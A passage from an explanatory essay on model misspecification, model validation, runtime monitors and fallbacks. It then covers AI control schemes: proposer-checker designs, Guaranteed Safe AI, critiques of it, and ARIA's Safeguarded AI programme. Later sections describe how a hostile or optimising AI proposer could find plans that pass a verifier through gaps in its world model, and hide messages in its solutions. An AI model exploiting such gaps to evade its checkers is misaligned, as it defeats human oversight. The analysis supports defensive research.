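It also depends on discounting and limited rewards, which cap the damage an error can do. A feedback loop may have no such cap. In the section on reachability, the system whose next state is 0.9x + w stays within 1 of zero if w is at most 0.1 in size, and within 1.2 if w is at most 0.12, so a 20% error in the disturbance bound moves the limit by 20%. In the reactor example from the same section, full cooling can hold a deviation of up to 0.8 degrees if the disturbance is at most 0.2 degrees per minute, but only 0.7 degrees if the disturbance can reach 0.3. An operator who relies on the 0.8 limit and lets the deviation reach 0.75 may see the temperature keep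 rising even at full cooling.

### Planning for models outside the set

One can also choose a policy with misspecification in mind. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, describe a decision maker who has a set Q of "structured" models, such as competing climate models, but suspects that none of them is right. The decision maker therefore also considers every other probability distribution, with a penalty for its distance from Q. In the most tractable version, the value of an option f with utility u(f) is

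V(f) = min over all p of {E_p[u(f)] + λ × min over q in Q of R(p‖q)}.

R(p‖q) is the relative entropy, which is zero if p and q are the same and grows as they diverge. The number λ sets the penalty, so a lower λ represents more fear of misspecification. If λ is infinite, the rule considers only models in Q and is ordinary maximin. Hansen and Sargent introduced the version with a single model q in economics, drawing on control theory, and extended it to a set in 2022.

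Suppose a bet pays 1 if an operation succeeds, and the models in Q put the probability of success between 0.8 and 0.9. Under maximin, the bet is worth 0.8. With λ = 1 it is worth about 0.70, and with λ = 0.25 it is worth about 0.38.

These values lead to a guarantee that weakens gradually. It follows from the definition that, whatever the true distribution p is,

E_p[u(f)] ≥ V(f) − λ × (distance from p to Q).

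If the true probability of success is 0.7, its distance from Q is about 0.03. With λ = 1, the formula then guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0.68. An ordinary worst-case bound over Q gives no guarantee when the true probability is outside Q.

The rule violates certainty independence, one of the axioms behind maximin. Mixing an option with a sure payoff lowers the stakes but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the decision maker is relatively less cautious about small bets than about large ones. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues show that anyone who keeps the full axiom must be neutral towards misspecification.

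The rule still takes Q as given. Relative entropy is infinite if p gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under q. So if every model in Q gives the operation a success probability of exactly 1, the bet is worth 1 for every λ above zero, and no degree of fear makes the decision maker prepare for failure. The rule protects against errors in the probabilities of known events but gives no weight to a hazard that every model omits.

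### Refuting a model set with data

A more direct approach is to test the set against observations. Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, do this for the model sets of robust control, which combine a nominal model with a perturbation and noise of limited size. They ask whether any permitted combination of perturbation and noise could have produced exactly the recorded inputs and outputs. If none could, the data refute the set. They add that the name "model validation" is misleading, because it is never possible to validate a model, "only to invalidate it".

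For example, suppose a device multiplies its input by 2, with an error of up to 10%, and measurement noise adds or subtracts up to 0.1. For an input of 1, the reading must be between 1.7 and 2.3. A reading of 2.4 refutes the set, but it does not show which assumption is wrong. The device may have changed, the sensor may be faulty, or the noise limit may have been too low from the start.

A reading of 2.08 is consistent with the set, but it could come from noise alone or from a multiplier that is 4% too high. An input of 10 would distinguish the two, because the output would be near 20 if the cause were noise and near 20.8 if it were the multiplier. Smith and Doyle note that engineers run many experiments for this reason.

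The simulations by Rohrs and colleagues show that data can fail to contradict a wrong model. In the case with a constant disturbance, all signals change very slowly, so the component missing from the model has almost no effect on them. The first-order model with a constant disturbance therefore fits the record almost exactly until the gain nears its limit. Until then, the data contain no evidence against the model because the signals have not tested it at high frequencies.

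For many of these sets, the test is a computation closely related to the structured singular value. It finds the smallest perturbation and noise that can account for the data. Smith and Doyle suggest repeating it while the system operates, since a steady rise in the size of the perturbation and noise may indicate wear and a sudden jump may indicate a failure. Their method needs frequency-response measurements. *A time-domain approach to model validation* (Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues, 1994) presents tractable tests that use the recorded signals directly.

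### Comparing a system with its reachable sets

Conformance testing applies the same idea to the reachable sets used in safety proofs. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) treats it as a search for a starting state and an input for which the model and the real system behave too differently. Finding such a case refutes the model, but a search that finds none may have missed one.

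How closely the model has to match depends on what the proof is about. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, compare three requirements:

- *Reachset conformance:* at each time step, the model's reachable set contains every output the real system can produce. This is enough to carry over a proof that some output never occurs.
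- *Trace conformance:* the model can reproduce every whole sequence of outputs. This also carries over proofs about the order of events.
- *Simulation conformance:* the model can reproduce the sequence of internal states as well, which requires measuring those states.

A pendulum shows why the first two tests differ. Suppose it hangs at rest until a single disturbance moves it to an angle of either a or −a, where it remains at the next step. The reachable set at both steps is {a, −a}. A record of a followed by −a would pass the first test, because each angle is in the set for its step, but the model cannot produce that sequence.

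Lützow and colleagues also repair models that fail. They keep the nominal model and use a linear program to find small uncertainty sets that account for all the measurements. On two simulated systems and data from an industrial robot, the repaired models covered new behaviour more reliably than models from two simpler methods, and their sets were similar in size or smaller.

Reachset conformance is necessary and sufficient for carrying safety proofs over from a model to the real system, according to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), but engineers can check it only on the samples they have. If the program used for the conformance test computes loose reachable sets, some measurements may fit only because the sets are loose. A more precise program could then prove the model safe using smaller sets that leave out behaviour the real system has already shown. The program used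 for the safety proof must therefore compute sets at least as loose as those used in the test.

A run of successful tests can support a limited statistical claim. If 1,000 independent test flights all agree with a set that engineers fixed in advance, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of such flights would violate it. Lützow and colleagues derive similar bounds for sets fitted to the data. These bounds hold for any distribution of flights but, like other guarantees from samples, don't cover flights in weather that the tests never included.

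### Monitors that run during operation

Tests before deployment cannot detect later changes. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle validated for certain levels of visibility and sensor quality. On the road, the vehicle has to keep checking that these conditions hold and work out what to do if they don't.

A runtime monitor can check each observed step against the model set. For the system whose next state is 0.9x + w, the monitor subtracts 0.9 times the last state from the new one and raises an alarm if the result is not between −0.1 and 0.1. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives such monitors from models that a theorem prover has verified. A fallback controller takes over after an alarm.

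If the sensors are accurate, the system started within 1 of zero, and the monitor has raised no alarm, then every step so far has obeyed the model and the state has stayed within 1 of zero. The next step could still violate the model. An alarm does not always mean immediate danger. A disturbance of 0.15 at x = 0.5 moves the state only to 0.6, far from the bad states that begin at 1.2. But a disturbance of 0.35 at x = 1 moves it to 1.25, so the alarm comes at the same time as the failure. The monitor can give a useful warning only if the first violation is too small to cause a failure by itself.

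When measurements are noisy or incomplete, one step may not reveal a fault. *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Harirchi and Ozay, 2016) applies model invalidation to a sliding window of recent observations. The systems it monitors switch between several nearly linear modes, and the monitor may not know which mode is active. An optimisation program checks whether any permitted combination of modes, noise and coefficients could have produced the window, and the monitor raises an alarm exactly when none could. Other monitors compare the output with an overapproximated reachable set. These never raise an alarm while the model set is correct, but they can miss behaviour that the model set excludes.

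Harirchi and Ozay also show how to limit the delay when engineers have a model of the fault. They call a fault T-detectable if no record of T steps could come from both the healthy and the faulty system. The monitor is then certain to raise an alarm within T steps of the fault's onset, and it needs to keep only the last T observations.

For example, suppose a healthy heating system gives readings between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees, and a fault raises the readings by another 0.3 degrees at each step. After three steps, a reading may be as low as 20.4, which still looks healthy. After four, it is at least 20.7, so the fault is detected within four steps. A fault that raises all readings by a constant 0.2 degrees might never cause an alarm, because the readings could stay between 19.7 and 20.5 forever. Only a limited class of faults is T-detectable. For others, the paper offers a weaker notion of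 detectability that uses knowledge of the order in which a fault's modes can occur.

The choice of what to monitor can matter more than the method. In the adaptive controller with a constant disturbance, the output error falls for hundreds of seconds before the failure, so an alarm based on a large error would come too late. The gain k rises the whole time, and an alarm at k = 8.5, half the limit, would come after about 110 seconds and leave almost 700 more. But to choose that level, the designer would need some idea of the limit, and the first-order model has no such limit.

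### The alarm must leave time to act

A fallback can keep a system safe only if it takes over while the system is in certain states. A monitor is therefore useful only if the system cannot leave those states after the problem starts and before the fallback takes effect. The available time must cover both detecting the problem and switching to the fallback.

Suppose the reactor's main cooling fails, and a backup can cool it by 1 degree per minute. With a disturbance of up to b, the backup can hold any deviation below 1 − b. If the deviation is x₀ when the main cooling fails, and then grows at x + b degrees per minute, the time available is

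t = ln(1/(x₀ + b)) minutes.

| Deviation at the failure | Disturbance up to 0.2 | Disturbance up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 degrees | 72 seconds | 42 seconds |
| 0.3 degrees | 42 seconds | 21 seconds |
| 0.5 degrees | 21 seconds | 6 seconds |

A monitor that takes up to 40 seconds to detect a problem, with a backup that takes 10 seconds to start, is fast enough only if the deviation was 0.1 and the disturbance is at most 0.2. Running the reactor closer to its target leaves more time for detection but usually reduces performance.

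The table also shows a general difficulty with fallbacks. If the alarm went off because disturbances are stronger than the model set allows, the deviation grows faster and the fallback can recover from fewer states. A proof that the fallback works under the original set no longer applies when the fallback is needed, so engineers have to prove that it works under a larger set. This is easier if the fallback is simple and has a lot of power in reserve, and if there is a safe state to wait in. A car can usually stop at the side of the road, but an aircraft must keep flying until it lands, so its fallback has to work for the whole descent.

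## Can such guarantees cover an AI system that acts in the open world?

A reactor controller can only heat or cool, and engineers can list most of what might disturb it. An AI agent that writes software, sends messages and orders supplies can act in ways its developers never considered, and its internals are usually too complicated to analyse. Some researchers therefore suggest checking each action the agent proposes instead of analysing the agent itself.

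### A proposer and a checker

In this design, an untrusted AI system proposes an action along with a proof that the action is safe. A small program checks the proof and allows the action only if every step is valid. Otherwise, the system falls back on something harmless, such as doing nothing.

The design relies on proofs often being much easier to check than to find. For the spiralling system in the section on reachability, finding the barrier certificate x₁² + x₂² − 1 might take a long search, but checking it takes only a few lines of algebra. The search program can be huge, opaque or even hostile, because an invalid certificate will fail the check.

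Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied such "suggester-verifier" agents in 2014 and found a problem when the agents rewrite themselves. Suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a faster one that uses the same verifier. To approve this, the old verifier needs a proof that whatever the new one approves is safe, which requires proving that the conclusions of its own logic are true. By Löb's theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove that about itself in general, so a simple verifier rejects even an obviously safe replacement. The problem doesn't arise if the verifier stays fixed and no proposed action builds another agent that relies on the same logic.

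A proof about software may concern only inputs and outputs, but a proof of physical safety also needs a model of what happens in the world afterwards. If the model of a road leaves out ice, even a checker that works perfectly will approve a plan that is safe only on dry roads. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a British research programme, therefore treats environment models as a "root of trust" that teams of people must audit. The checker may be small, but a model of a national power grid is large, and an error in either can let a dangerous action through.

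### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of designs with three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Together, these must produce a quantitative guarantee that meets three conditions:

- *Specification:* it expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- *Verifier:* it guarantees that the AI system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that becomes correct as computing time grows.
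- *World model:* it covers "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that matter to the specification. Where feasible, it overapproximates them conservatively.

The condition on the world model is the hardest to meet, and the words "where feasible" weaken it, because they allow a model that only estimates some of the effects. The condition on the verifier is also flexible. An estimate that eventually becomes correct may still be far too low when someone stops the computation, for example because it has missed a rare kind of failure. Two systems can therefore both count as guaranteed safe even though one has a much stronger guarantee.

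Even the weaker versions differ from ordinary testing, in which developers try many inputs and estimate how often the answers are unsafe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. Dalrymple's thesis asks instead for a claim of the form

for every C in I, P(the system behaves unsafely in C) ≤ p,

where I is an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. This is a set-wide claim of the kind in the first section, with a limit on the probability of failure under each condition.

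One specification in the thesis allows at most a one in 10,000 chance that someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI system had done nothing. This excludes accidents that would have happened anyway. But it requires modeling what would happen both with and without the system's actions, and a mistake about either can invalidate the result.

The thesis also describes how to build such a system, in a workflow that it calls a "gatekeeper":

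1. AI models help experts write the environment model and the specification, and people review every change.
2. Developers train an AI controller to do the task well and to be easy to verify.
3. Another AI model searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification under every condition in I.
4. A formally verified program checks the proof, and operators deploy the controller only if it passes.

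Here the checker approves a whole controller before deployment, whereas the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, described in the section on data, evaluates individual actions by estimating a bound on harm.

### Can anyone write a good enough model?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that strong guarantees about major AI threats are unlikely in the near future. One of its examples is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in the computer's programming, but they proved nothing about the landing or about what would happen if a transistor failed. The paper cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

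Dickson also doubts that anyone can model a serious AI threat accurately enough for proofs about the model to matter. He argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating its effects on a whole human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. A whole-body simulation would also need detailed data about the body at the start, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes.

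*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a guarantee needs a model that is sound but not necessarily exact. For example, one could show that a virus cannot infect people by checking every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells and finding none that lets the virus in. This requires modelling only a tiny patch of cell membrane rather than a whole body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is the usual drawback of overapproximation.

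This answers Dickson's argument about exact predictions and complete starting data. Reachability analysis likewise starts from a set of possible states, so nobody has to measure the true one precisely. Imprecise probability and infra-Bayesian hypotheses extend the same approach to unknown probabilities. But these methods only make it possible to state a limit, such as "no pair of proteins lets the virus in", and someone still has to establish that the limit is true.

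In biology, that may be extremely hard. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the biological modelling behind such proposals is far beyond the state of the art, partly because it would require quantum chemistry. The protein test also misses some kinds of harm. Dickson points out that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a human cell. Such a sequence could pass the test because it wouldn't need to cross the membrane by itself.

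Dickson also expects any guarantees to cover only short periods. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the black-box simplex architecture, a design for which short periods are enough. It pairs an advanced controller with a simple backup. The proof only has to show that the backup will still be able to keep the system safe after the next step or two, not that the advanced controller is safe forever.

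In the reactor example, the backup can hold any deviation below 0.8 degrees if disturbances are at most 0.2 degrees per minute. Suppose an AI controller proposes to turn off the cooling for six seconds to save energy. If the deviation is now x, it will be at most

1.105 × (x + 0.2) − 0.2

when the six seconds are over. This is below 0.8 if x is below about 0.70, so the checker can approve the proposal in that case and otherwise switch to the backup. It can repeat this test every six seconds for years without analysing the AI controller at all.

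The method works only if the backup can make up for a bad step. No backup can recall a released virus or make a stranger forget a password. A proof about such an action has to cover all its later consequences, even if the action itself is brief. Runtime monitoring, which the reply also recommends, has a similar limit, as the previous section explained.

The reply accepts much of Dickson's conclusion. It recommends guaranteed safe AI for scientifically well-understood fields where chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It also excludes AI systems that could discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, because their plans might rely on effects missing from every model people have written. An agent that does general office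 work and exchanges messages with strangers would mostly fall outside these limits.

The two sides still disagree about how much AI can help. Dickson thought AI would get better at finding proofs, but that the harder work of modelling and specification might have to wait for superintelligence, which would be too late. The reply predicts that AI assistants will draft models for people to audit. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised thesis from May 2026, Ammann explains that as AI does more of the proving, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to understand them.

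Dickson's last objection is that a proof may be valid but not describe the machine in use, which could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. The reply suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. Ammann still lists this among the programme's open challenges.

### A search can find what the model leaves out

Suppose that a model set omits something important, but only one plan in a million passes the checker because of the omission. For a plan drawn at random, the risk is negligible. But an AI system may consider many plans before proposing one. If it examines N independent plans, the probability that at least one of them benefits from the omission is

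1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ.

| Plans examined | Probability of finding at least one such plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.095 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.632 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.99995 |

Finding such a plan is harmless if the system picks one of the approved plans at random, but dangerous if the omission makes the plan look better. Suppose a model of an electricity grid leaves out the heating of an old transformer, and overloading that transformer saves money. A proposer that minimises cost will choose a plan that overloads the transformer whenever it finds one, without intending to deceive the checker. A hostile proposer would look for such plans deliberately. In both cases, the checker receives one plan with a valid proof and can't determine how many others the proposer discarded.

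This is a form of the optimizer's curse. As the section on data explained, the curse does not affect a guarantee over a set that contains the true environment, so selection is a danger only when the set omits that environment. In that case, it helps very little that the set is adequate for typical plans. Testing three million random plans without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that at most one plan in a million is unsafe, and a search over a million plans could still have a 63% chance of finding an unsafe one.

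The calculation assumes that the plans are independent, which they rarely are. A search that produces many near-copies of the same plan has fewer chances to find a flaw. But a search that improves a plan step by step may reach the flaw in far fewer than a million attempts, because each step towards it raises the score. The gatekeeper workflow includes such a search, since it trains controllers to pass verification. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argues that proof checkers are harder to game than ordinary software tests, because a proof must cover all cases. A proof does cover every case in the model, but it gives no protection against cases the model omits.

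One defence is to limit the proposer's choice. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one, so that the proposer can only give it or withhold it. A weaker version limits how much information the choice of solution can carry. These limits are meant to stop an AI system from hiding messages or harmful effects in its solutions, but they also reduce selection. With ten bits of choice, the proposer has 1,024 options, and the probability that any of them benefits from the omission is at most about 0.1%, provided they are typical plans. With 20 bits, it can be 65%. A thousand separate ten-bit choices together carry almost the same risk as one 20-bit choice.

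Requiring a unique solution can be unsafe if the task is to find the cheapest plan. Only one plan may qualify, and in the grid example it is likely to overload the transformer. It would be safer for a trusted program to draw a plan at random from the cheapest 1% of those the checker would approve. If one approved plan in a million is unsafe, at most one in 10,000 of the cheapest 1% can be unsafe. The operator would pay somewhat more for electricity, but this limit on the risk would hold even though the model is wrong.

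### What ARIA's programme has built

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, is backing the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. Under Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, the programme was to demonstrate a verified AI system that outperformed existing operations in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple hoped this would help build a consensus for using the most advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In his simplified model of the incentives, he assumed that such systems could make the world safe enough for unrestricted AI within 15 years, and in the meantime deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

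The plan had three parts: a modelling language with a proof checker, AI models that could use them, and applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects on the theory behind the language, 15 of them still active. The projects share the aim of finding a way to soundly overapproximate many different fields. Kosoy's project on learning theory is among those that have closed. For applications to physical systems, ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million in a first phase and planned a second phase worth £8.4 million. Nine teams took part in the first phase, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

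In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part, which was to receive £18 million. Dalrymple explained that AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities the team would have developed were likely to arrive soon anyway. ARIA moved the money to the modelling and proof tools and widened their purpose to include software and hardware.

ARIA later also cancelled the second phase of physical applications. The applications were originally meant to show a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general chat service. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that this plan assumed developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that this assumption had proved wrong. Ammann's thesis adds that an early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The thesis makes cybersecurity the initial focus and aims to improve society's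 resilience to AI. These decisions postpone the hardest test of the gatekeeper design, controlling something physical, but they are not evidence that the design fails.

The first phase has produced groundwork for that test. ARIA highlights SAILS, a project led by the start-up HASH on medicine supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test AI tools. This work is still some way from a proven guarantee for a supply chain in operation.

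Formal verification has gone much further in software. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that verifies the seL4 operating-system kernel, completed a proof that the kernel isolates applications from one another on AArch64, a common type of processor. Under stated assumptions, no application can learn another's information without permission, and an attacker who breaks into one program cannot use it to compromise a critical one. The proof covers every application that might run on the kernel, including hostile ones, so it holds across a very large set of environments. An earlier American programme, HACMS, used verified components including seL4 in a manned helicopter, and Ammann reports that they withstood sustained attacks by expert testers.

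Guarantees are easier to give for software because engineers design its environment. A processor, unlike a human cell, has a written specification. Even so, the model of the environment can leave something out. The seL4 proofs, for example, don't cover information that leaks through timing, such as how long an operation takes, and attackers have good reason to look for such leaks.

The new application projects test whether AI can make such proofs much cheaper. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals dated 20 May, invited some teams to build verified security software and others to attack it. Under the call, the builders work in eight-week cycles, and a central partner tries to break each system. Each building team receives £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. By November 2026, ARIA was funding eight projects with a total of £22 million.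 Their goals range from protecting code on millions of Android devices to containing AI agents.

Proving that an agent is contained requires a much smaller model than proving that its actions are harmless. A proof that an agent cannot open certain files or network connections requires a model of the computer but not of the world outside it. Such a proof does not cover the effects of the messages and code that the agent is allowed to send out, so an agent with broad permissions could still do a great deal of harm. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open how far verification will have spread by then from cybersecurity to other kinds of engineering.
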